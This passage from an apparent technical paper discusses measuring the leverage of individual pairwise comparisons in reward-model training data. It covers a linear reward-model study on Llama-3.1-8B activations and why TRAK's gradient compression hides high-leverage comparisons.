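The closest measurement is in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), which fits linear reward models to fixed activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons each from HH, PKU-SafeRLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, and tests them all on UltraFeedback comparisons. A measure of how well each training set connects to the test data helped explain accuracy beyond what margin size explained. But this measure describes a whole dataset, so it cannot reveal a few extreme comparisons.

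The same set-up would be enough to compute last-layer leverage scores, which takes one pass through the data and the inverse of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, the average score without a penalty would be 0.41, so even a typical comparison would have considerable leverage. Hoaglin and Welsch's suggested threshold, twice the average, would be 0.82. With all 160,800 HH comparisons, the average would be 0.025, and unusual comparisons would be easier to see.

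Scores for the whole network would be harder to obtain, because the gradients are too long to store without compression. TRAK, one of the methods that Driss and colleagues tested, uses random projection to compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers. This roughly preserves lengths and angles but not leverage. With 155,577 comparisons, the data can fill all 1,024 dimensions, and a comparison that was alone in its direction before compression is no longer alone afterward. So a low score after compression would not rule out high leverage in the network itself.
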